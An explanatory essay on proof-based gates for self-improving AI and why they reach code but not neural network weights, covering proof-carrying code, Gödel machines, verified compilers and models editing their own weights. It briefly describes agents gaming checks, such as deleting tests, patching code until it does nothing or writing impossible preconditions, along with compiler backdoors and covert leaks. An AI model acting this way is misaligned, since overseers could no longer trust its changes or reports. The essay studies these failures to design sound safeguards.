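# Why checking each self-modification by proof does not reach neural network weights

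## What a proof-based gate does, and what it means to change weights

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself to work better. It can change a piece of its program, a line in a settings file, or the numbers inside its neural network. Such a change can also make the system worse or dangerous, so there must be a way to decide which changes to install. One very strict method is a formal gate, a rule that allows a change only if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a written requirement.

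Engineers already build gates of this kind for programs. The common view is that no such gate can work for the numbers inside a neural network, called its weights, because nobody can write down what the new numbers must do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that production systems treat an agent's changes to its own weights as out of scope, because an agent could in principle alter its own values that way.

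### Proposer, checker and proof

The proposer is the part of the system that suggests a change, and today it is usually a language model. It produces an artifact, such as a program, a configuration file or a file of weights. Someone has already written a specification, which is a requirement stated precisely enough in a formal language to be used in a proof. The artifact comes with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program called the checker checks each step of that proof. If every step is valid, the system adopts the change. Otherwise it keeps the old version.

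Necula and Lee (1996) described a proof-based gate in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. It lets an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, run code from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code there must attach a proof that the code obeys it. For the network packet filters they tested, a one-time validation of the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran without further checks. They reported that producing the proofs was the hard part.

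Researchers have since built successors to this for Linux, and *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a small example. A user's program writes two records back to back into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes b bytes, where b is anything from 0 to 800, and the second takes the remaining 800 − b bytes. The program cannot overflow the buffer, because the second record ends at byte b + (800 − b) = 800. But the kernel's own analysis tracks the second record's starting point and length as two unrelated numbers between 0 and 800, so it calculates a worst case of 1,600 and rejects the program.

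At this point the kernel writes out a formula, P ∧ ¬C ("P and not C"). P is what holds on this path through the program (b lies between 0 and 800), and C is the safety condition (the write ends at or before byte 800). The formula is true for any value of b that is possible on this path and makes the write end past byte 800. If there is no such value, the program is safe, and an untrusted solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of that. Here the proof has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. Each step names one of 50 permitted rules and cites any earlier steps it needs, and the last step is a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the rule named in each step gives the stated result.

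Checking a solution can be easy even when finding it is hard, because the solver has to search through a vast number of possible steps, while the checker only has to follow the steps the solver chose. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds.

The asymmetry holds even for enormous proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the proof assistant Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) notes that an AI wrote it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within about a day dozens of people had compiled it, several checkers had accepted it, and the community certified it as correct. Human experts only had to vet the statement of the hypothesis, which they had already done because it was part of Mathlib,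 Lean's standard library of mathematics.

"Easy" here means mechanical, but a mechanical check can still need a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts what it took to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, so compiling the proof required borrowing one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

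Because the checker verifies every step, the proposer can be unreliable or even hostile, and the only effect is more rejections. *ProofSketcher* (2026) pairs a language model with a proof checker and places trust only in the checker. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if someone alters the code or the proof in transit, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

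That leaves the checker and the specification to trust, and both have had errors in practice. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker of an earlier Linux system, which was about five thousand lines of C. Some of its steps accepted the user's conclusion without verifying it, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. Their replacement checker has its own proof of correctness. Lean also adopted a verified checker after people found bugs in its existing one in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker that is proved consistent and can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

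A bad specification has no comparable repair. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets the variables be zero. No proof of it will compile, which at least exposes the mistake. A statement that is true but isn't the intended one is harder to spot, because its proof can compile. For around 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. A gate with the wrong specification will install the wrong changes even though each has a valid proof.

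A check is sound if it never accepts a change that violates the specification. A sound check can still reject any number of good changes, and in general it can't avoid rejecting some. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, with no bound on the programs involved, no procedure that always finishes can both refuse every non-improvement and catch every available improvement. Exhaustive checking can do both when evaluation is bounded and the list of proposals is finite.

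### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most general form of this idea. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, never fully built, that may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Its initial software, p, consists of a policy for dealing with the world and a proof searcher. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and keeps the candidate rewrite in a variable named switchprog. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the goal. A proof can grow only by an axiom, by an inference from lines already in it, or by a direct reading of the machine's own memory, so a wrong line cannot get in. The goal is a utility function, typically this one:

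u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed from τ = now to τ = T

Here s is the whole state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value given s and Env, when the environment responds according to the probability distribution μ. So u is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

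A rewrite goes ahead when the searcher has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, which leaves time to finish checking. The variable switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine carries on as before. The sign ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set to the given value". So the inequality compares two futures that start at t₁ from states that differ only in this bit. The left side is the future in which the machine runs the rewrite, and the right side is the one in which it keeps its old software, which will go on searching for other rewrites.

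The right-hand side therefore already includes anything a longer search might have found. A machine that switches has proved that switching now is better than waiting for a better change, which is a stronger result than proving that the new version beats the current one. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the chosen utility function and provided the axioms are consistent. A relaxed variant replaces > with ≥, so the machine accepts any change that provably does not make things worse.

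The original definition allows changes to weights as well as code, since the rewrite may change any part of s except what the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock. Schmidhuber mentions learning methods for recurrent neural networks among those that could supply the initial policy, and the weights of such a network would be bits in s like any others. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the stored weights of current agents, like their code, have a finite encoding in bits.

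A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because its time runs out. Some improvements look provable. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to make. The proof only has to settle whether making the change is more useful than not making it, without calculating how useful either would be. For a retrained network, the axioms would have to cover what people will ask of it and how reward depends on its answers, and it is hard to see where anyone would get such axioms. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, cite the difficulty of obtaining proofs in learning systems, where the evidence comes from noisy measurements, and replace the proof with a statistical certificate. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026),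 practical systems have generally done something similar.

A formal gate can also require much less than utility. The Linux kernel required only that a write end by byte 800, whether or not the program was worth running. Designers can also prevent the proposer from changing the checker, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite even its proof searcher. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrite their own methods for proving theorems, but they cannot edit the fixed runtime that handles verification and scoring.

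### Weights, and three ways of changing them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next piece of text. Much of the calculation in a layer is multiplying a vector x by a matrix W, which is a grid of numbers, to get a new vector Wx. The entries of these matrices are the adjustable numbers, called weights.

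The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights, and current models have far more. The program that carries out the multiplications is short and seldom changes. Nearly all of the difference between a good model and a useless one of the same size is in the weights, which training set without any engineer choosing them one by one.

Fine-tuning is more training, on selected data. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples, works out for each weight which direction would lower that error, and moves all of them a small step:

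θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ is the list of all the weights, L is the error (the "loss"), ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. People choose the data and the step size, but the resulting numbers come out of the arithmetic, and typically almost every weight has moved a little.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. The layer uses W + BA in place of its original weight matrix W. If W is m by n, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is a small number such as 4. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) treats a self-modification as a proposed change to a list of parameters, and tests the theory on GPT-2 with a rank-4 adapter of 147,456 numbers, about 0.12% of the model. (The count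 matches an adapter on one 768-by-2,304 matrix in each of the twelve layers, since 12 × 4 × (768 + 2,304) = 147,456.) Although the adapter is small, BA has the same dimensions as W and can change the layer's output for nearly every input.

A direct weight edit skips training. Suppose a vector k appears at some layer whenever the text mentions a certain subject, and the layer ought to give v there instead of Wk. One short formula does it:

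W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so kᵀk is a single number, the squared length of k. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For any other vector x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀx / kᵀk, which measures how far x overlaps with k and is zero when the two are perpendicular. This algebra proves how the edit changes this layer's output, but not what the model will write once the altered vector has passed through all the later layers.

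### Four proposals from a coding agent

Picture a coding agent that fixes bugs in a company's software. It has a language model at its centre and ordinary code around it, which searches files, runs tests and retries commands that fail. It proposes four changes to itself:

- (a) a faster version of the function that searches files;
- (b) a new retry limit in its configuration, five attempts instead of three;
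- (c) a fine-tune of its language model on tasks it has already solved;
- (d) a short formula applied to one layer, so that the model uses a library function's new name instead of the old one.

Real systems come close to this. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to change the code around its model and a small adapter that steers the model, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Its gate works to a fixed error budget, so it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof that each change is correct.

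An obvious specification for the search function is that it returns the same results as the old function on every input. For the retry limit, the specification could be a bound on total waiting time. The company wants the fine-tune to produce a model that fixes more bugs and gets no worse at anything else, but nobody has turned that into a formula. The edit to one layer is harder to classify because it has an exact requirement for the layer but only an informal goal for the whole model.

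### The argument in premises

The case against putting weight changes through a formal gate goes like this:

1. A formal gate can accept a change only if there is a specification for the proof to be about.
2. Nobody can prove a learned proposer correct once and for all, so the gate has to check each change separately.
3. A change to weights has no specification of its output: nobody can state formally what the new network must do.
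4. Therefore a change to weights cannot pass a formal gate by proof.

A formal gate requires a specification by definition. The second premise also looks right, and adding another network as a critic does not get around it, because implementing a neural checker does not establish that the checker is sound, according to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. But the premise is less independent than it seems. Proving the proposer correct would mean proving something about a network's weights, so whatever makes a weight change hard to specify also makes the proposer hard to specify.

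The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can mean two things. It may mean that no formal requirement captures everything people want from the new network, which seems hard to dispute. Or it may mean that no formal requirement applies to the new network at all. This is false as stated, since "the edited layer maps k to v" is a formal requirement and the algebra above proves that the layer meets it. The conclusion follows only from the second reading, because a gate can accept a change based on any written requirement, however partial. The Linux kernel's requirement was also partial, but still useful. So the argument depends on whether anyone can write a useful partial requirement for a whole network and prove that the new weights meet it.

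## Accepting a change to code or configuration by proof

Change (a) replaces the coding agent's search function with a faster one. Suppose the old function takes a set of files F and a query q, reads every file in order, and lists each line that contains q. The new function uses an index, a table showing which files contain each sequence of three characters. For the query "retry", it looks up "ret" and reads only the files listed there, in the same order as the old function. For a query of one or two characters, it still reads every file.

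A specification for a function usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Here they could be:

- Precondition: for every three-character sequence t, the index lists exactly the files in F that contain t.
- Postcondition: new(F, q) = old(F, q), meaning the same lines in the same order.

The proof has to cover every possible set of files and every query. For short queries it is immediate, because the new function does what the old one did. For a longer query q, let t be its first three characters. If the new function skips a file, the index does not list that file under t, so by the precondition the file does not contain t. Any line containing q would also contain t, so the skipped file has no matching line, and the old function would have listed nothing from it either.

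A machine-checked version takes more steps, because the code goes through the files in a loop and the proof must hold for any number of passes. The usual tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Here it is "after i files, the new list equals what the old function lists for those i files". It holds at i = 0, when both lists are empty, and the argument about skipped files shows that if it holds for i, it holds for i + 1. After the last file, it is the postcondition. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, notes that most developers have never learned to write such annotations and proposes that a language model add them. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail, so it does no harm.

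The agent submits the text of the new function and the proof. The gate combines that text with the company's specification to produce the theorem, so the agent can't submit a proof about some other function. The checker then checks each step of the proof. Suppose the agent had forgotten to handle short queries. A search for "if" would find no entry in the index and return nothing. No valid proof would exist, so the gate would keep the old function.

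The precondition needs a proof too. Any edit the agent makes to a file can put the index out of date, so all code that writes to a file must have a postcondition that the index is current when the code finishes.

The specification doesn't cover speed, so the agent can measure it instead. If the measurement is misleading, the company has a slow function that still gives the right answers. CryptOpt, a research tool for cryptographic code, already works this way. It tries random variants of a piece of machine code, times them on real hardware and keeps the fastest. A formally verified checker then confirms that it computes the same function as the original.

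### The retry limit

Change (b) raises the number of attempts from three to five. Suppose each attempt can run for 30 seconds before the agent stops it, and the agent pauses for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds between attempts. With n attempts, the longest possible wait in seconds is

T(n) = 30n + 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

Three attempts can take up to 93 seconds, five up to 165, and six up to 211. If the company allows 180 seconds, it can prove once that the loop in the code that reads the setting finishes in time for every n from 1 to 5. After that, a change to the setting needs no new proof. The gate only has to check that 1 ≤ n ≤ 5, so it accepts five and would reject six.

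The proof assumes that the operating system stops a command after 30 seconds. It also covers only waiting time. A command that adds a line to a file and then fails could now add five lines instead of three, and the range constraint would not prevent it.

### Why proofs about programs combine

These proofs are possible because a programming language can have a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct does. Take the assignment x := x + 1. For x ≤ 5 to be true afterwards, x + 1 ≤ 5 must be true beforehand, so x can be at most 4. For an "if" statement, the proof covers both branches. For two pieces of code that run one after the other, the rule is:

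If {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q}, then {P} A; B {Q}

Here {P} A {R} means that if P is true when A starts, R is true when A finishes. In the search example, A is the code that writes to a file, B is the search, and R is the statement that the index is current.

Even a very long program is built entirely from a language's limited set of constructs, so a proof can follow the program's text piece by piece. Code that calls the search function relies only on the function's precondition and postcondition, so proofs about the callers remain valid when a later version meets the same two conditions.

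The same method works for programs that translate other programs. Tolmach and Klaus explain in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the proof shows each construct translates correctly, then extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. CompCert, a verified C compiler, is a well-known example.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates human-readable programs into machine code. The translated program must behave like the original, which is an unusually clear specification. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own successor, which makes it the clearest example of self-improvement by proof.

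Let K₀ be a compiler, already in machine code, that someone has proved correct. A person or an AI writes the source text C₁ of a better compiler, perhaps one that produces faster programs, and proves that C₁ translates every program correctly. K₀ then compiles C₁ into a new machine-code compiler, K₁. Because K₀ is correct, K₁ behaves like C₁, and C₁ is a correct compiler, so K₁ is one too. The next round has the same form:

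1. K₀ is correct.
2. If Kₙ is correct and Cₙ₊₁ has a proof of correctness, then Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ(Cₙ₊₁) is correct.
3. Therefore every Kₙ is correct.

With a proof for each change, the hundredth compiler is as trustworthy as the first. If tests replaced the proofs and each round had an independent 1% chance of letting a fault through, the chance of at least one fault in 100 rounds would be about 63%.

If the source text stays the same, one proof covers all the rounds, but the improvement soon stops. A deterministic compiler that keeps recompiling the same source produces identical machine code from the second round on. A compiler that searches for fast code within a time limit is an exception, because a faster compiler gets further before time runs out.

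The induction also needs its base case, K₀. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to certain programs and copies this behavior into any new compiler it compiles. The source text of the programs and compilers can all be clean, so the proof has to cover the machine code that runs, not just the source text.

CakeML is a verified compiler written in the language it compiles. Its developers ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant, which gave them a theorem about the resulting machine code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, can't compile itself because its developers wrote it mostly in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. CakeML does not generate improvements to itself, so a self-improving version would still need a component that proposes them.

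A compiler proved correct can still leak secrets, because a source program has many correct translations and the specification allows any of them. If a company runs the compiler as a service for many customers, the compiler could encode one customer's code in its choice of translations for another. For example, ten routines that can appear in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode 21 bits per program. The time the compiler takes can also leak information, even when its output is fixed.

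Researchers have fixed some of this with stronger theorems, which require each run to have a single behaviour, including its timing, that depends only on non-secret data. They have also proved that certain compilers introduce no timing leaks. These proofs were possible only after someone thought to consider timing.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much work for most software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C. It took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues in *Pre-QED* (2026). The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream by reducing this work. Eleven months later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*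 that it had.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs, made with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Fuzz tests can only sample the possible inputs, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ inputs of 64 bytes alone. For 239 of these tests, the proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes makes the program crash.

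Lim and colleagues describe the project's automatic process, which compiles the library and its test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Added instructions turn invalid memory accesses into visible crashes. The process then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate the theorem, no part of which is written by hand. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

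When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The process then generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude had to prove it, so each code change was subject to a formal check. An agent could cheat by patching a program until it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To discourage that, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

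The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes can trigger. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, though Keles puts it at a billion. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

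In a few cases, the project also addressed more than crashes. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. OpenNET reports that when the project compared the interpreter with the real CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The other roughly 850 programs involved known edge cases. This is close to what change (a) requires, a new implementation that gives the same results as the old one.

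Anthropic states that the guarantees cover only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in and a fixed memory budget, running on a model of RISC-V. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to the standard library glibc at run time. The prover also failed on some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these without proofs, so a gate that requires proof would have to reject those programs.

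Others have started to extend the range. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete x86 program that includes glibc. Even the string comparison routine is much harder to verify there, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps against 14 and 4 in the simpler RISC-V library. The proof assumes one particular model of processor. At Google DeepMind, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report more than three million lines of Lean proof about the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. That work covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

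### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain definitions. Tolmach and Klaus object that the definitions may not match the real code, and the theorem may not match what people wanted.

When a language model reads a program and writes a formal description of it, the description is likely not to match the code. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the version in the appendix of the original paper on the method. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

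The Anthropic and Theorem project avoided this by generating its theorems from the machine code itself. It still had to trust its models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a huge amount to trust. Tests can help because they run the real system rather than a model of it. Cai and colleagues ran their proved checker for Linux on about 64 million altered proofs, and it never crashed or hung. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the underlying Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

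A wrong theorem is harder to catch. Lim and colleagues describe a library that reads data in chunks. The data is 64 bytes long, and a program asks for 40 bytes, then for 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the request with the total of 64, so it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The library's fuzz test reads only once and never triggers the bug, so a proof that the test never crashes is valid even though the library is broken. Lim and colleagues propose tests that turn their input into any legal sequence of calls, and have published such tests for 29 libraries. Proving that these tests never crash is harder, because the proof must cover sequences of any length.

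A theorem can also be true because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case where a model had to formalise the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of its formal statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

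A theorem can be true and relevant but too weak to justify accepting a change. For example, a proof that a search function never crashes doesn't rule out a function that always returns an empty list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect.

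Change (a) avoids much of this because the old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to define a good search. However, the new function must also reproduce the old one's errors. If the old function skips files in some unusual encoding, a version that reads them will fail the proof, and the company would have to write a new specification before it could accept the fix.

The specification above is also incomplete. Its postcondition covers only the list that the function returns, so a function that returned the right list but also deleted a file would pass. The company has to add that the function changes nothing else.

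The company should write the specification itself, including the precondition, because an agent that wrote the precondition could make it impossible to satisfy and then prove whatever it liked. Requiring every caller to prove the precondition gives further protection, since no caller that actually runs could prove an impossible one. The theorem must also cover any sequence of edits and searches, because a proof about a single search on a fresh index would miss an index that goes out of date, just as the single read missed the bug in the library. If the company does all this, it can install the new search function without anyone reading its code.

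## What the checker receives when the change is to weights

The coding agent's other two proposals are (c), a fine-tune of its language model, and (d), a short formula applied to one layer. In both cases the gate receives a file of new weights, perhaps with the program that produced it. These changes are written in symbols, as code is. A file of weights is a finite string, the script that fine-tunes a model is ordinary code, and a weight edit can be shorter than the search function in change (a). The common distinction between symbolic artifacts, such as code and configuration, and weights therefore doesn't explain where proof works and where it fails. If being written in symbols were enough, both (c) and (d) could pass.

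### Edits short enough to read

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had language models edit their own weights with formulas like the one in change (d). Their main model has 27 billion weights. It receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics and works in a Python session, where it can read its weights and write new values. The session blocks any code that computes gradients or runs an optimizer, so the model can't train itself, and every new value has to come from a program it wrote. It can run the weights up to 20 times per session, either to answer practice problems or to see its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

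Nearly all the answers that the model finished were correct, but many ran out of tokens first. In one session it compared its hidden states at layer 8 for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. It took the direction from the first group's average to the second's, scaled it to length one, and called it u. Then it changed the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output:

W_new = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

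If the old output for an input x was y = Wx, the new one is y − 0.05(uᵀy)u. The number uᵀy measures how far y points along u, so that part of the output shrinks by 5% and the part perpendicular to u stays the same. A checker could verify this in a few lines. But the same algebra holds for any other direction and any other layer. The model had already tried removing such directions at layers 56 and 48, and no test that used more than ten problems showed an improvement from those edits.

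To find out whether an edit helps, Fan and colleagues use a paired test, in which the old and new models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. With n answers per problem, the change on problem i is

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (new gradeᵢⱼ − old gradeᵢⱼ)

where a grade is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the old model gets three of eight answers right and the new one gets five, dᵢ is 0.25. The average of dᵢ over all problems estimates the change in accuracy. To see whether chance could explain it, they flip the sign of each dᵢ at random, 100,000 times, and count how often the average comes out at least as high as the real one. The layer-8 edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, and the random flips matched that 3.8% of the time.

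In eight further sessions, the framework tested an edit on 256 reserved practice problems and showed the model the result before the model could submit the edit. The model withdrew in five of these sessions. In three of the five it had found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the edit gained only 0.2 points on the reserved problems, with a standard error of 1.2. The model submitted an edit in the remaining three sessions. The table lists those three edits, the layer-8 edit, and one by a smaller model with 9 billion weights.

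| Edit | Where | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| W − 0.05uuᵀW | two matrices in layer 8 | +1.1 points |
| W − 5uuᵀW | two matrices in layer 63 | +4.0 points |
| add 0.5 to a bias | all 48 linear-attention layers | +6.6 points |
| add 3.0 to the same bias | 7 linear-attention layers | +0.5 points (may be chance) |
| mostly random noise | 23 blocks of weights in the 9B model | −47.5 points |

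Anyone can read these edits in full, but no one can tell from the text alone which ones help. Replacing 0.05 with 5 reverses the output along u and makes it four times as large, instead of shrinking it. The edit with 5 gained more than the edit with 0.05, though someone who saw only the formulas would probably have picked it as the dangerous one. The two bias edits both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, with a standard error of 1.2. On the held-out problems, where answers could be four times as long, one gained 6.6 points and the other almost nothing.

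The 9B model's edit added random noise to its weights and reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0% on 200 held-out problems. Every answer ran to the token limit in garbled text. Someone reading the edit could tell that random noise was probably a bad idea, but the model had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have shown a loss in accuracy.

### Checks on the file

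A gate can still check a lot about a file of weights exactly, starting with the file's identity. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice two different files never share one. If the file being installed has the same hash as the file the company tested, the company knows they are the same file. The match doesn't show what the file does, but without this check every other result could be about a different model.

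The gate can also check the form of the new weights. Fan and colleagues' framework saves a changed block of weights only if it has the same shape as the old one and all its values are finite. It rejects changes to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer, and it rejects edits that multiply a whole block by a constant. A program can check these formal requirements without proof search, but the edit that ruined the 9B model met all of them.

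Comparing the old and new files bit by bit shows which layers changed. For a LoRA adapter, the gate can confirm that the original weights are untouched, which guarantees that the company can remove the adapter and get its old model back. This check doesn't show that the adapter's effect stays local, because every later layer works on the altered output. The number of changed blocks doesn't show how good an edit is either, since the best edit in the table changed 48 blocks and the worst changed 23.

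The size of a change is just as easy to compute. The layer-8 edit changed its two matrices by 0.6% and 0.1% of their norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Size alone is a poor guide to harm, as Fan and colleagues found when they damaged a copy of the 27B model on purpose. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise and tried three strengths, measured against the normal spread of that matrix's weights. On 24 easy problems, with four answers each, the results were:

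- undamaged: 69.8% correct
- noise at 20 times the normal spread: 70.8%
- noise at 60 times: 66.7%
- noise at 200 times: 0%

With so few answers, the small differences mean little. But replacing eight rows with noise 20 times as large as the original weights did no visible harm. A limit on the size of a weight change can support a proof only if someone also knows how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

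The damaged copy also provides the best evidence that inspecting weights can reveal something useful. Fan and colleagues gave this copy to the 27B model and told it only that some values were corrupted. The model divided the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for the others. The model then limited the weights in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median. This change alone raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

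So a gate could, for example, reject any file with a ratio above 200. That would catch the broken copy, but it would also reject the copy with noise at 60 times the normal spread, which still worked and would have a ratio of roughly 420. Large weights can also be useful. The model also applied its limit to 19 undamaged matrices, and after that full repair the copy reached only 33.0%. People learn where to set such a threshold by running the model.

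### Checks on the training run

The fine-tune in change (c) has no short formula, but the gate can examine how the trainer made it. The company could prove that the training script computes θ − η∇L(θ) correctly, reads only the declared data, changes only the adapter and stops after a set number of steps. That would rule out faults such as a wrong sign that makes the model worse at every step. But a correct script will still produce a bad model from bad examples. If the coding agent "solved" some of its tasks by deleting the tests, the script would train the model to delete tests more often.

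A correct script also doesn't show that a particular file came from it. Running the script again may not reproduce the file exactly, even if the file did come from it, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that making every bit repeatable slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%.

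Cryptographers have a stronger method, the zero-knowledge proof of training. It lets a trainer show that a declared run produced certain weights, without revealing the weights or the data. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing protocols prove that the iterations of the training procedure produced the final model from the committed training data and a random seed.

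Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main parts of a proof of training. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that prevent it from swapping the data or weights later. It then writes each operation of the run as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and the "sumcheck" protocol proves such sums in rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the trainer replies with a small polynomial, and the number of terms halves. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total has a negligible chance of passing them all. For functions that are hard to write as equations, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

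Proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that a fixed model gave a certain answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to training being long, stateful and often randomised. Kaizen, an early system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training iteration on an image network with 10 million weights.

LoRA makes the task easier because only the adapter changes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves all three parts of a LoRA step: the model's calculation, the gradients and the update. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times the time of the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take about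 four minutes to run and almost three days to prove, or more than nine days if the trainer had to redo the commitments at every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, which takes 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and produces a final proof that a laptop can check in 181 milliseconds.

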